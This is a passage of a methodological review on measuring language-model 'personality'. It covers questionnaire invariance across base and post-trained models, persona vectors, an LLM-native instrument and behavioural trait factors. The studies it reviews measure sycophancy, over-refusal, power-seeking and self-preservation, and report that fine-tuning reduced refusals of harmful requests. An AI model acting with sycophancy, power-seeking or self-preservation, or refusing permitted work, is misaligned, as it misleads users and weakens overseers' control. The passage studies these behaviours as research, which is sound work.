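Larger models may really have more favourable self-descriptions. But every desirable trait would also rise with size, and every undesirable one would fall, if all the models had the same favourable self-description and the small ones expressed it weakly, with scores shrunk toward the midpoint. The study's trait averages can't separate these explanations. Checking whether a score crosses the midpoint can help, because shrinkage can pull a score toward the midpoint but not past it. Han and colleagues' results offer a little evidence against shrinkage as the whole explanation, because it should also have moved extraversion and conscientiousness, unless the models' levels of these traits were near the midpoint.

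Song and colleagues also checked whether the replies that models favour shifted in the same direction as their self-descriptions. They used 104 real questions to chatbots, advice columns and forums, each with five ready-made replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how close each reply was to their own thinking, and these ratings showed which replies appeal to people with particular values or traits. A model's score for benevolence, for example, is the average log-probability it gives to the replies tied to benevolence. After post-training, the standardised scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness rose in seven cases and fell in five, with an average change of zero.

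Post-training changed which replies the models favoured. The changes across all ten values were similar in the four pairs, with an average cosine of .78 between pairs. But within a pair, the change in reply scores was almost unrelated to the change in questionnaire scores (an average cosine of −.10). The similarity across pairs may not reflect values at all. The score adds up log-probabilities over the whole reply, so a new preference for a certain length or style would affect all four pairs in the same way. The replies are also fixed texts that a post-trained model might never write itself, so the method could miss a real increase in benevolence.

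These studies support only the claim that questionnaire scores rise with post-training and with size. The questionnaires don't establish that post-training made the models more benevolent or agreeable, because none of the studies tested configural, metric or scalar invariance between the groups, and the reply scores didn't show a matching rise.

### Stability and reliability

Post-training seems to make questionnaire answers steadier. In Han and colleagues' six pairs, the spread of scores was significantly smaller after post-training for all of the six traits except agreeableness. The reported drop is 40% to 45% in the paper's text but 60% to 66% in a figure caption. The test compares the spread in all base answers with the spread in all post-trained answers. If that spread includes differences between the six models, part of the drop may come from the models becoming more alike. The questionnaire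 could then have become less reliable for comparing them, as in the calculation above.

Answers near the end of a scale also have less room to vary. A model that answers 5, the top of the scale, nine times out of ten and 4 otherwise has a standard deviation of .3. Training that moves answers toward the end of the scale therefore tends to reduce their spread. The larger models in Tosato and colleagues' study had both more extreme scores and less variable answers, and some of their extra stability may come from this limit.

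Tosato and colleagues put the items in 250 random orders, set the temperature to zero, and asked the questions one after another in the same conversation. The standard deviation of a model's answer to a given item was smaller in larger models (p < .001), but it was still above .3 in models with more than 400 billion parameters. The effect on a trait score depends on whether a change of order shifts the answers to different items in the same direction. The Big Five Inventory has eight to ten items per trait. If the answers to nine items vary independently, each with a standard deviation of .3, their average has a standard deviation of .3 / √9 = .1. If each order shifts all nine answers in the same direction by the same amount, the average has a standard deviation of .3. The difference between two such models' scores, based on one order each, would have a standard error of .14 in the first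 case and .42 in the second. Many of the reported personality differences between models are no larger than .42.

The advantage of large models also depends on what the researcher varies. Keeping earlier questions in the conversation made models above 50 billion parameters more consistent and smaller ones much more variable. The main comparison by size kept those questions in, so it probably shows a steeper improvement with size than separate conversations would. Rewording the items made the four largest models significantly more variable than reordering alone did, but had no significant effect on smaller ones. A large model may have learned to answer a familiar sentence in a particular way whatever the order, so its answers could be stable without reflecting much of a trait. Answers to items adapted for language models were as unstable as answers to the originals, so unsuitable human wording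 is not the main reason for the variability.

Researchers also assess reliability by checking whether items or questionnaires that should measure the same trait agree. Agreement between two tests of the same construct is called convergent validity. Across 18 models, Serapio-García and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, found stronger evidence of reliability and validity in larger and instruction-tuned models. Tosato and colleagues, citing an earlier version of that work, note that reliability comparable to human tests appeared only with specific prompts. The study supports the claim that reliability changes with size and tuning, but it doesn't show that scores mean the same thing in a small base model and a large tuned one. If the items barely correlate with each other in the base model, there may be no common scale on which to compare the two.

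The effect of size was more mixed in Song and colleagues' main analysis, which compared long and short versions of the same questionnaires in eight post-trained models. In three of the four model families, the two versions ranked the ten values more similarly in the larger model, but this was true of the Big Five traits in only one family. In the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the two Big Five rankings correlated at just .21. With only five traits to rank, a single model's correlation can change a lot when two close scores swap places. Still, size alone does not guarantee that two versions of a test will agree.

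Agreement between two tests, or convergent validity, is weaker evidence when the tests share a style. Statements about being helpful, forgiving and considerate make it obvious what they measure, and a model that recognises this can answer them consistently in any questionnaire. In Song and colleagues' eight models, long and short questionnaires correlated at .74 for values and .77 for traits, while the long questionnaires and the reply scores correlated at only .31 and .26. Among humans, questionnaire scores did predict which replies people identified with, so the two methods are not unrelated. For values, the larger model in every family had the higher correlation between questionnaire and reply scores, though in one family only by .01. For traits, this was true in two of the four families.

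### Evidence that the meaning of scores changed

Han and colleagues also tested whether the relations between traits change, by predicting self-regulation from the Big Five separately for base and post-trained models. In the post-trained models, all five traits were significant predictors, mostly in the directions found in human research. In the base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness were significant. Their coefficients were smaller than in the post-trained models, but the confidence intervals overlap, so only the relations of openness, extraversion and neuroticism to self-regulation clearly changed.

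Han and colleagues interpret this as a more coherent personality. A simpler explanation is that post-training makes answers less noisy, which would make the relations between traits look stronger even if they had not changed. The observed correlation is the true correlation between the traits multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores. If two traits correlate at .60, the observed correlation is .30 when both scores have a reliability of .5, and .54 when both have a reliability of .9.

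A tendency to give desirable answers would also produce this pattern, because it would lead a model to report high self-regulation, high conscientiousness and low neuroticism together. Each regression also uses only six models. Five slopes and an intercept can fit six model averages perfectly, so most of the information has to come from repeated answers by the same models, and those answers are not independent.

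Even if the relations between traits really changed, invariance could still hold. In Σ = λψλ′ + Θ, ψ contains the relations between constructs, and a multi-group analysis allows it to differ between groups. Conscientiousness and self-regulation could become more closely linked in a model while every item kept the same loading and intercept. Han and colleagues' result therefore supports a claim about reliability or trait relations, but doesn't establish whether the scores mean the same thing in base and post-trained models.

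Hsu and colleagues studied trait relations with far more respondents. They used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires on subjects such as empathy, mood, personality and loneliness, with 114 items and 16 subscales in all. They gave a model a student's answers to one questionnaire and asked it to answer the others as that student would. They tested seven pairs of base and post-trained models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. This is a persona design, so it measures how the models portray students rather than how the models describe themselves.

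The researchers compared the correlations between subscales in a model's answers with those in the human data and calculated two statistics. Alignment is the correlation between the two sets of correlations, and it shows how well the model's answers reproduce which attributes go together. The slope shows whether the relations between subscales are too weak or too strong in the model's answers. For example, if two pairs of subscales correlate at .2 and .4 among students, a slope of 1.5 means that their correlations would differ by .3 in the model's answers instead of .2.

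Alignment rose with size and reached .81 in the post-trained version of Qwen 14B. The slope also rose, from about .5 in the smallest post-trained models to 1.53 in Qwen 14B. The relations between attributes are thus too weak in small models and too strong in large ones. Post-training raised the slope by .22 on average (p = .011). It rose from 1.00 to 1.35 in Llama 8B and from 1.28 to 1.53 in Qwen 14B.

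Noise in the students' answers could explain some of the exaggeration, because lapses of attention lower the human correlations but don't affect a model's answers. When Hsu and colleagues corrected for this using the reliability of the seven whole questionnaires, the slopes for models of at least 7 billion parameters stayed between 1.19 and 1.39. When they corrected each of the 16 subscales instead, the slopes fell to between .62 and .92. They trust the first correction more, because several subscales have only two items, which makes their reliability hard to estimate. That seems reasonable, but the evidence that large models exaggerate is still weaker than the raw slopes suggest. The comparison between base and post-trained versions is more secure, since both use the same human correlations.

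The answer format could still account for part of the difference, because all models received raw text. Hsu and colleagues repeated the test on the post-trained version of Qwen 14B with 50 students and the proper chat template. With weighted averages of the digits, the slope was 1.44 without the template and 1.34 with it, while alignment hardly changed. That difference of .10 is almost half the average effect of post-training. The unfamiliar raw-text format made the relations stronger, so Huynh's assumption that an unfamiliar format can only weaken a model's responses appears to fail for this statistic.

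Post-training thus changes how strongly the models connect the attributes of the people they portray. Either less noisy answers or stronger relations between the constructs would produce this result. The study did not test configural, metric or scalar invariance, because it analysed subscale scores rather than item loadings.

Its data would allow such a test. Each version of a model answered for the same 272 students, a large enough sample for a factor analysis of a single questionnaire, such as the 20 loneliness items, nine of which are reverse-keyed. A researcher could treat the base and post-trained versions' answers as two groups and constrain first the loadings and then the intercepts to be equal across them. Because every student appears in both groups, the analysis would need to allow the two sets of answers to correlate, as psychologists do when they test the same people twice.

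Song and colleagues found the most direct evidence of a change in meaning by rewording the items. Most items in the values questionnaire name the value they measure, for instance by stating that it is very important to someone to help the people around them. The reworded items describe behaviour, such as being the first person a friend calls when the friend is stranded at an airport. If post-training changes only how much a model endorses each value, and both sets of items measure the values equally well in the base and post-trained versions, answers to the two sets should change similarly. The table gives η² for the values questionnaire, for which chance level is .23.

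| Pair | Original items, base | Original items, post-trained | Reworded items, base | Reworded items, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | .485 | .642 | .476 | .367 |
| Gemma3-4B | .194 | .523 | .457 | .546 |
| Gemma3-27B | .490 | .748 | .463 | .449 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | .499 | .540 | .417 | .425 |
| Average | .417 | .613 | .453 | .447 |

After post-training, answers to the original items depend more on which value the item measures, but answers to the reworded items do not, on average. Song and colleagues suggest that post-trained models recognise the value in an openly worded item and give the approved answer. If so, a higher score on such an item would partly reflect recognition, and the item would show differential item functioning between the base and post-trained models.

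The experiment makes a change in meaning plausible for openly worded value items, but the evidence is limited. The effect goes the same way in all four pairs, but with four pairs the smallest possible one-sided p-value is .0625. On the Big Five Inventory, the pattern appears in only two of the four pairs. The reworded items are also less recognisable in general, so they may be worse measures of the values. Finally, η² doesn't directly estimate loadings or intercepts. It can rise because a model separates the values more sharply or because it answers items for the same value more alike.

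Song and colleagues also compared questionnaire scores with reply scores before and after post-training. The table gives the rank correlation between a model's questionnaire profile and its reply profile.

| Pair | Traits, base | Traits, post-trained | Values, base | Values, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | .40 | .40 | .30 | .47 |
| Gemma3-4B | .60 | .30 | −.32 | .13 |
| Gemma3-27B | .60 | −.10 | .67 | .21 |
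| Qwen3-30B-A3B | .50 | .50 | .62 | .55 |
| Average | .525 | .275 | .318 | .339 |

For the Big Five, the average correlation fell from .525 in the base models to .275 in the post-trained ones, but the whole drop comes from the two Gemma pairs. None of the eight trait correlations is significantly different from zero, and with only five traits, swapping two neighbours in one ranking can change the correlation by as much as .4. If a questionnaire did predict a model's preferred replies before post-training but not after, it would have lost part of its meaning. For values, the average barely changed, although the correlation rose by .45 in one pair and fell by .46 in another.

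The method of collecting answers matters here too. When the same four post-trained models wrote out their Big Five answers in the main analysis, their average correlation with the reply scores was −.07 instead of .275. For Qwen3-30B it was −.50 instead of +.50. The two analyses also used different prompts, so the response format may not be the only cause. But the gap between the two averages is larger than the apparent effect of post-training, so the fall from .525 to .275 is weak evidence that the meaning of the trait scores changed. The missing chat template could also have contributed to the fall, since it puts the post-trained models at a disadvantage.

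Post-trained models' questionnaire scores are also poorly related to their behavior in tasks. Han and colleagues gave 12 of these models tests of risk-taking, social bias, honesty and conformity to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected from humans, when chance would be 50%. This share was somewhat higher for larger models, at 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but only the Qwen3 result was clearly above chance. These results are a reason to doubt that the scores mean the same thing for these models as for people. Han and colleagues did not give the tasks to base models, so the results can't show whether post-training changed what the scores mean.

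### Directions inside the model

Researchers can also look for traits in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) did this at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish intermediate versions. They had each version write text expressing a trait and text expressing its opposite, then took the difference between the average activations. This difference is a persona vector, a direction that corresponds to the trait. Adding it to the activations while the model writes should make the trait stronger, and a second language model rated how strongly the resulting text expressed the trait.

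The four traits were evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from the base model still worked in the fully post-trained one. This supports the idea that post-training draws on existing representations instead of building new ones. During post-training, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, reduced only the effect of the impoliteness vector. The next stage, direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, reduced the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors. A final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made little further difference.

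The study did not use a questionnaire, so it estimated neither loadings nor intercepts and cannot show whether a sycophancy questionnaire would work the same way before and after post-training. Two versions of a model can share an internal direction for sycophancy but turn it into different ratings, for example because one has learned never to admit to flattery. The results give some reason to expect such a difference. If the same push along a direction changes a model's text less after preference optimisation, the link between the internal state and the output has weakened, and a similarly weakened link in a questionnaire would appear as a lower loading.

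Successful steering is also weak evidence that two representations are the same. The earliest usable vectors still strengthened the trait, although their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about .3. The study shows some continuity in how the model represents these traits, but it does not directly support any of the three claims about test scores.

Hsu and colleagues found much less continuity with a similar technique. They extracted a direction for each of their 16 subscales and compared the angles between the directions with the correlations in the students' answers. The match was .66 in post-trained Qwen 14B but only .13 in its base version, and none of the seven base models exceeded .14. Small post-trained models showed no clear match either, although the directions extracted from small models were unreliable.

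Both findings can be true, because a base model may have a direction for each trait even if those directions don't correlate the way the traits do in humans. The difference between the findings may also come from the prompts. For the base models, Moskvoretskii and colleagues rewrote their prompts as third-person stories about a character named Alex, which a model that continues text can easily follow. Hsu and colleagues gave base models the same raw instructions as post-trained ones, including one to answer as the person who gave the listed responses. A base model that doesn't follow instructions may not adopt the profile, in which case the missing structure would be another effect of the prompt's wording.

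## A questionnaire written for language models, refitted without each developer's models

Psychologists wrote nearly all the questionnaires in the previous sections for people, so poor results could come from the items. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, tried to rule this out with a questionnaire about things that language models do. This study, cited earlier as an example of a small sample, used 25 models and 240 items. It has appeared under more than one title.

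Contreras started from 12 kinds of behaviour that other researchers had described in language models, such as over-refusal, flattery and unsolicited elaboration. Each kind has 20 statements to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse", and five scenarios with four possible replies, for a total of 240 direct items and 60 scenario items. The statements describe observable habits and avoid words like "feel" and "enjoy". They also avoid "always" and "never", because such words tend to draw the same answer from every model. About half of the direct items are reverse-keyed. The 25 models, from 17 developers, answered each item 30 times.

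### How 240 items became five factors

After recoding the reverse-keyed items, Contreras analysed the direct items from runs 1 to 15, weighting the data so that each model counted once. An algorithm searched for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between items, and a rotation that allows factors to correlate made the loadings easier to interpret. Contreras kept the 100 items whose largest loading was at least .40 and whose other loadings were all below .30.

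The number of factors is less certain. Contreras had planned to choose it by parallel analysis, which suggested 19. Many of those factors had three or fewer strong items and were hard to interpret, so Contreras compared solutions with five to nine factors and picked five. Since five was the smallest number in the comparison, three or four factors might have done as well.

| Factor | Items | A high score is meant to indicate | Answer that raises the score |
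|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | Adapting to the user and engaging with them | Disagreement, on all 29 items |
| Deference | 26 | Treating instructions as fixed and withholding judgement | Disagreement, on all 26 items |
| Guardedness | 16 | Refusing or holding back when in doubt | Agreement, on all 16 items |
| Boldness | 10 | Taking creative risks and expressing opinions | Agreement, on all 10 items |
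| Verbosity | 19 | Adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help | Agreement, on all 19 items |

The last column, which follows from the scoring key in Contreras's appendix, is worrying. The questionnaire included reverse-keyed items to control for a tendency to agree. If models answered according to the content of the items, a factor like Boldness should include both statements that bold models accept and statements that they reject, but none of the five factors includes both. Some factors even score nearly contradictory statements in the same direction. A model raises its Responsiveness score by rejecting "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification", and also by rejecting a statement that it follows instructions exactly as given. It raises its Boldness score by agreeing that it states things plainly without qualification, and also by agreeing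 that it adds reminders that individual situations differ.

Response bias would produce this pattern. It would also make such one-directional scales look consistent, as in the panel of 56 models, so the five scales' high alphas (at least .930) are weak evidence that they measure traits. A single tendency to agree can't be the full explanation, because it would make all five scores correlate strongly, and only three of the ten correlations exceed .28 in absolute value. But those three have the signs that a shared bias would produce: −.63 for Responsiveness and Boldness, −.64 for Deference and Guardedness, and .43 for Responsiveness and Deference.

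The Deference scores have a related problem. All 25 models score between 1.01 and 1.98, so their average raw answers to the 26 statements lie between 4.02 and 4.99. Most of these statements describe good conduct, such as re-examining the evidence when a user objects. A model that answers "agree" where others answer "strongly agree" will score as more deferential, even if it is only avoiding the end of the scale.

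### Two halves of data from the same models

The factors from the two halves of the runs match closely (φ ≥ .957), as do those based on each model's mean answers (φ ≥ .990). Contreras writes that these checks address whether the factors would generalise to a new sample of models, but both use the same 25 models.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that each model picked a random answer to each of the 240 items and repeated it in all 30 runs. The answers would reflect no constructs, but the two halves would contain the same numbers, so φ would be exactly 1 for every factor. A different set of 25 models would produce unrelated factors. The real data resemble this case in that the factor scores from the two halves correlate at .965 to .994.

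With 25 models, 24 dimensions are enough to reproduce the answers to all 240 items, and by random-matrix theory the five largest would account for about 30% of the variance in the imaginary data. Contreras's five factors account for 31.2%, so that percentage alone is not evidence of structure. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Contreras's total includes noise between runs, so the factors must explain a larger share of the differences between models.

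### Removing one developer at a time

Testing new models would be the best way to find out whether the factors depend on this pool. Contreras instead removed models from it, one developer at a time, in the following steps:

1. Drop all the models from one developer and extract five factors from the remaining models in the same way as before.
2. Rotate the new loadings to match the original ones as closely as possible (a Procrustes rotation). Without this step, the same factors could look different because the software placed the axes differently.
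3. Calculate φ between each new factor and its original, and note the lowest of the five values.
4. Count how many of the 100 items still have their largest loading on their original factor.
5. Calculate the smallest canonical correlation, which compares the two sets of five factors as wholes and does not depend on the rotation. It is 1 if both sets span the same space, and it is low if at least one dimension of the original is largely missing from the refit.

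| Developer removed | Models removed | Lowest φ | Items on original factor | Smallest canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | .611 (Verbosity) | 90% | .462 |
| Anthropic | 3 | .806 (Guardedness) | 94% | .701 |
| Google | 3 | .839 (Boldness) | 94% | .618 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | .913 (Guardedness) | 98% | .683 |
| Moonshot AI | 1 | .867 (Boldness) | 96% | .591 |
| Each of the other 12 | 1 | .915 to .996 | 98–100% | .755 to .992 |

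Across the refits, 90% to 100% of the items stayed on their original factor, and the refits' lowest φ values had a median of .981. But 13 of the 17 developers contributed only one model, so most refits used 24 of the original 25 models and were bound to resemble the original fit. All three refits that removed three or more models had a lowest φ below the .85 threshold.

The share of items that stay on their factor is also a lenient measure. An item whose loading on Verbosity fell from .60 to .25 would still count as staying if all its other loadings were smaller.

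Verbosity's φ of .611 is the clearest failure. The canonical correlation is also low, so an unlucky rotation did not cause it. OpenAI may train its models in a way that links these 19 items, or a single model may create most of the factor. The data in the appendices support the second explanation. GPT-5.4 Nano's Verbosity score is 3.72 standard deviations below the average, while OpenAI's other three models are each about a third of a standard deviation above it. The squared standardised scores of 25 models sum to 24, and Nano contributes 3.72² = 13.8, or 58% of the variance between models. The other three OpenAI models together contribute less than 2%.

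One such outlier can make unrelated items correlate. Suppose 24 models' answers to two items are uncorrelated, with a standard deviation of .5 on each item, and a 25th model scores 2.5 points below their average on both. The correlation across all 25 is then .50. If something like this happened with the Verbosity items, their loadings mostly reflect how Nano differs from the other models and are a poor guide to whether Claude is more verbose than Gemini. Refitting the factors with only Nano removed would test this explanation.

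Guardedness, by contrast, seems to depend partly on a difference between the Claude family and the other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 have the two lowest scores, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is also well below average. Together these three models contribute about 46% of the variance. This difference matters more for comparisons between families than a single odd model does.

Contreras concludes that the structure is not an artifact of any one developer, but also says that it may depend on this pool of models. The second statement fits the evidence better, because Verbosity is not an established factor with the models available, and Boldness can shift noticeably when a single model is removed.

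### Poor fit and unrelated scenario answers

Contreras also tested the five factors on runs 16 to 30 with a confirmatory model in which each item loads on one factor. Its CFI was .528, and the planned standard was above .90. Exploratory structural equation modelling (ESEM), which lets every item load on every factor, raised the CFI only to .646, so small secondary loadings can't explain most of the misfit. The RMSEA was .079 for the confirmatory model and .072 for ESEM, just within the limit of .08, but this index can look acceptable when the items are only weakly related.

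Long questionnaires tend to have a low CFI, and shorter versions of this one fit better. The confirmatory model had a CFI of .813 with the six strongest items per factor and .864 with the four strongest. With those four, ESEM gave a CFI of .943. Some of this improvement may come from choosing the items with the clearest loadings in the same 25 models. A 20-item version might be a good starting point for a study of new models, but the fit of the full questionnaire gives little support for five factors.

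The scenario items raise a separate doubt because, on average, a model that rated itself high on a behaviour was no more likely to choose replies that show it. Contreras compared the models' rankings on the direct items and the scenario items for each of the 12 planned behaviours, and the average correlation was −.067.

Contreras suggests that the two formats engage different response processes. Response bias could contribute, because a habit of agreeing affects ratings but not a choice between four replies in random order. The scenario scores may also be unreliable, because each behaviour has only five scenarios, and this would pull the correlation toward zero. The comparison covers the 12 planned behaviours, not the five factors. Even so, a researcher comparing two models on one of these behaviours could easily reach opposite conclusions with the two formats.

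### Why the refits do not test invariance between families

Each refit compares a pool of models with most of the same pool, whereas an invariance test compares one family with another. The refits can therefore miss a complete failure of invariance. Suppose two items have a covariance of .64 among 22 models and −.64 among the three models of one developer, and both groups have the same means. In the full pool the covariance is

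(22 × .64 − 3 × .64) / 25 = .49

Without the three models, it is .64. In both cases a single factor with two equal positive loadings fits, so φ = 1, even though the items work in opposite ways in that developer's models.

A refit can also fail when invariance holds. GPT-5.4 Nano may really be terse, and the Verbosity items may work the same way in all 25 models. Removing Nano would then take away most of the variance in the trait, and the analysis could no longer find the factor.

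The refits also compare only loadings, so they can't show whether a difference in scores comes from unequal intercepts or from a difference in the trait. The Claude models could score low on Guardedness because they are less willing to agree with statements about refusing, even if they refuse as readily as other models.

Fischer and Karl (2019), in *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R*, call exploratory factor analysis with Procrustes rotation the least rigorous of the common approaches, because it shows how similar the loadings are overall but usually can't identify which items differ. φ is more informative when the groups don't overlap. *What's hampering measurement invariance* recommends estimating the loadings separately in each cluster of groups and treats a φ below .96 between any two clusters as a sign that some items work differently. Contreras's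 pool has too few models from any one developer to estimate loadings separately for each.

The repeated runs can't make up for this, because the items are asked in separate conversations, so a model's answers to different items are unrelated from run to run. Contreras calculated alpha for each factor across each model's runs. Apart from three values of exactly 1.00, the results range from −.86 to .49, and most are close to zero. A multi-group analysis therefore has no factor structure within each model to compare.

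A researcher could instead give a short version of the questionnaire to many more models and compare those from two developers that have each released dozens. They could also create several hundred altered copies of one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model that differ in traits such as verbosity, then test whether the two groups have equal loadings and intercepts. This would compare two models rather than two families, but repeating it with other models from each developer would show whether the result generalises.

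Researchers can also test for differential item functioning. Fischer and Karl describe a version that uses logistic regression to predict the answer to one item from the respondent's total score, the group, and the interaction between score and group. A difference between groups at the same total score means that the item's intercepts differ, and an interaction means that its loadings differ. The test still requires many models per group and a total score that is not itself biased.

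### Self-reports and behaviour

Even a structure that held in every family would only show that models describe themselves consistently. To compare self-descriptions with behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 everyday prompts and had 151 people rate 300 of them on the five factors. Across the 25 models, self-reported scores and human ratings correlated at .09 on average. An earlier version of the paper gave −.01, before Contreras corrected an error in how items with negative loadings were scored. The ratings were noisy, but Contreras estimated that they were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 to .78, depending on the factor. Han and colleagues had found a similar gap between self-reports and behaviour with questionnaires written for people, so the gap is probably not mainly due to using human traits that don't suit models.

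Verbosity had the highest correlation with human ratings, at .40, but the estimate was not significant and ranged from .20 to .47 when Contreras removed one developer's models at a time. GPT-5.4 Nano probably accounts for much of the correlation, since the human raters also gave it the lowest verbosity score of all 25 models.

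## Behavioural trait factors in a base model, its post-trained version and a second family

Since models' self-ratings predict their behaviour poorly, researchers can score the behaviour itself. Hunter and colleagues did this for 24 traits, including narcissism, cooperation and power-seeking, by asking models open questions and having another language model judge the answers. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, its base version Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and Nvidia's much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The study therefore compares two training stages within one family, and two families whose models also differ in size.

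### Raising one trait and scoring the others

Hunter and colleagues used four methods to strengthen a trait in the altered copies that serve as respondents. They used a system prompt to instruct the model to show the trait. In few-shot prompting, they placed eight example questions and answers expressing the trait before the real question. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate 50 such answers, most written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight answers to each training question, the judge scored them for the trait, and training made answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For seven traits, the researchers also fine-tuned copies to weaken the trait.

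Each trait had at least 100 test questions of its own. The judge, GPT-5.6-luna, first decided whether an answer contained any evidence about the trait. If it did, the judge rated the trait from 0 to 100, and otherwise the answer was left out. Hunter and colleagues converted each rating s to a logit:

log(q / (1 − q)), where q = (s + .5) / 101

Taking logits stretches the ends of the scale, so that a rise from 50 to 60 counts as .40 and a rise from 90 to 95 as .70. They averaged the logits over a trait's questions, divided by the standard deviation of that trait's logits in the same model and its altered copies, and subtracted the unaltered model's score. They call a change in a trait that the alteration did not target spillover. For example, fine-tuning on answers that claim sentience raised self-preservation by an average of 1.10 across the three models.

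The researchers dropped 24 of the 240 trait-raising runs because they moved the targeted trait by less than .2. The remaining copies are distributed as follows.

| Alteration | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 23 | not used | 23 |
| Few-shot examples | 18 | 22 | not used |
| Fine-tuning to strengthen a trait | 19 | 23 | 20 |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 23 | 23 |
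| Fine-tuning to weaken a trait | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 89 | 75 | 73 |

The three groups thus do not all contain the same alterations. Few-shot examples and fine-tuning both made the base Qwen model more agreeable and more caring toward the user, but neither method did so in the post-trained version, probably because post-training had already raised these traits so far that they had little room to increase. The base group therefore contains several kinds of copies that the post-trained group lacks.

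### Three factors

For the factor analysis, Hunter and colleagues kept the 19 traits closest to constructs from human psychology. They ran a separate exploratory analysis for each model, extracting three factors and rotating them so that they stayed uncorrelated. The loadings below are averages over the three models.

| Factor | Traits with their largest loading on it |
|---|---|
| Narcissism | Narcissism (.86), claiming superintelligence (.85), risk affinity (.83), power-seeking (.81), sycophancy (.73), claiming sentience (.54), resource acquisition (.51) |
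| Agreeableness | Agreeableness (.88), caring about the user (.83), punitiveness (−.68), caring about animals (.59), virtue ethics (.50), spitefulness (−.44), neuroticism (−.43) |
| Honesty-humility | Honesty-humility (.92), cooperation (.78), rule-based ethics (.75) |

Sixteen of the 19 traits load most strongly on the same factor in all three models. The exceptions are neuroticism, utilitarian ethics and self-preservation. The average loading of self-preservation on its best-matching factor is only −.07. The trait may be unrelated to the factors, or its loadings may have opposite signs in different models and cancel out. In either case, researchers can't use these factors to show that scores on self-preservation, a trait of interest for safety, mean the same thing in each model.

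Hunter and colleagues compared each model's factors with the consensus of the other two models, and φ was at least .92 in every comparison. When they repeated the analysis after shuffling the scores within each trait, which destroys all correlations between traits, the 95th percentile of φ expected by chance was .58. This test is easier to pass than the one in the audit of persona-prompted models, which kept the sizes of the loadings and shuffled only their labels. But the three factors here involve such different traits that a φ of .92 would probably pass the harder test too.

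By the usual thresholds, .92 means that factors are similar, though not equivalent. Comparing a model with a consensus also gives a slightly higher value than comparing it with another model, because averaging cancels some of the differences. If all three models are equally alike, with a φ of c between any two, and the consensus is a simple average, then each model's φ with the consensus of the others is

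c × √(2 / (1 + c))

A value of .92 then corresponds to c = .90. When Hunter and colleagues compare the post-trained Qwen model with the other two, half of the consensus comes from its base version. Only the comparison of Nemotron with the two Qwen models is purely between families.

The number of factors is less settled than their content. Parallel analysis supported three factors for both Qwen models and four for Nemotron. Extracting three from each simplifies the comparison but leaves out whatever Nemotron's fourth factor describes. The three factors account for about half of the variance, so the traits could still behave differently across models in the remaining half. The number of factors also depends on the choice of traits. An earlier version of the study, with a somewhat different set of traits, found six.

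### Similar factors, different responses to training

The same training can affect models differently even when their factors are similar. Hunter and colleagues tabulated the effects of fine-tuning for each model, with a row for each targeted trait and a column for each measured one. These tables correlated at about .69 on average between models. To see why this is compatible with a high φ, suppose two alterations change two traits as follows.

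| | Model A, trait 1 | Model A, trait 2 | Model B, trait 1 | Model B, trait 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alteration 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Alteration 2 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The traits rise and fall together in both models, so each has one factor with equal loadings, and the factors are perfectly congruent (φ = 1). But every alteration that raises the traits in one model lowers them in the other, and the effects correlate at −1. Invariance does not require a training run to change the latent variable by the same amount in every model.

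The correlation of .69 is therefore weak evidence against invariance. The true correlation is probably higher, because each run used a single random seed, which adds noise to the measured effects. If those effects had a reliability of .8, the correlation without noise would be .86.

A larger difference appeared between the two training stages. The effects of few-shot examples predicted the effects of fine-tuning fairly well in the base model (a correlation of .67), but the correlation was only .16 in the post-trained model. Few-shot prompting would therefore be a reasonable substitute for fine-tuning when studying the base model, but a poor one for the post-trained model.

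One likely reason is that fine-tuning partly undoes post-training. Averaged over the targeted traits, fine-tuning made Qwen3.5-9B show less care for the user, refuse fewer harmful requests and claim sentience more often. Across the 24 traits, these average shifts correlated at .88 with the differences between the base model and its post-trained version. The correlation was still .72 after Hunter and colleagues allowed for a general pull toward the middle of the scale. Few-shot examples leave the weights unchanged and may not cause this reversion, and the base model has no post-training to undo.

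If that is the explanation, the low correlation of .16 may have little bearing on the factors, because the researchers subtracted each method's average shift before the factor analysis. Few-shot prompting was also less effective in the post-trained model, where it failed for six traits, compared with two in the base model. Smaller effects are harder to distinguish from noise, which would lower the correlation further.

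The reversion causes a different problem for the comparison of training stages. The fine-tuned copies of the post-trained model have moved partway back toward the base model, so the two groups may be more alike than the two original models are. Subtracting the average shift does not solve this, because fine-tuning could also restore the base model's relations between traits. The correlation of .88 measures the direction of the movement but not its distance, so the size of the problem is unclear. Comparing only few-shot copies would avoid the problem, but one version has only 18 of them and the other has 22.

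### What the three groups share besides the factors

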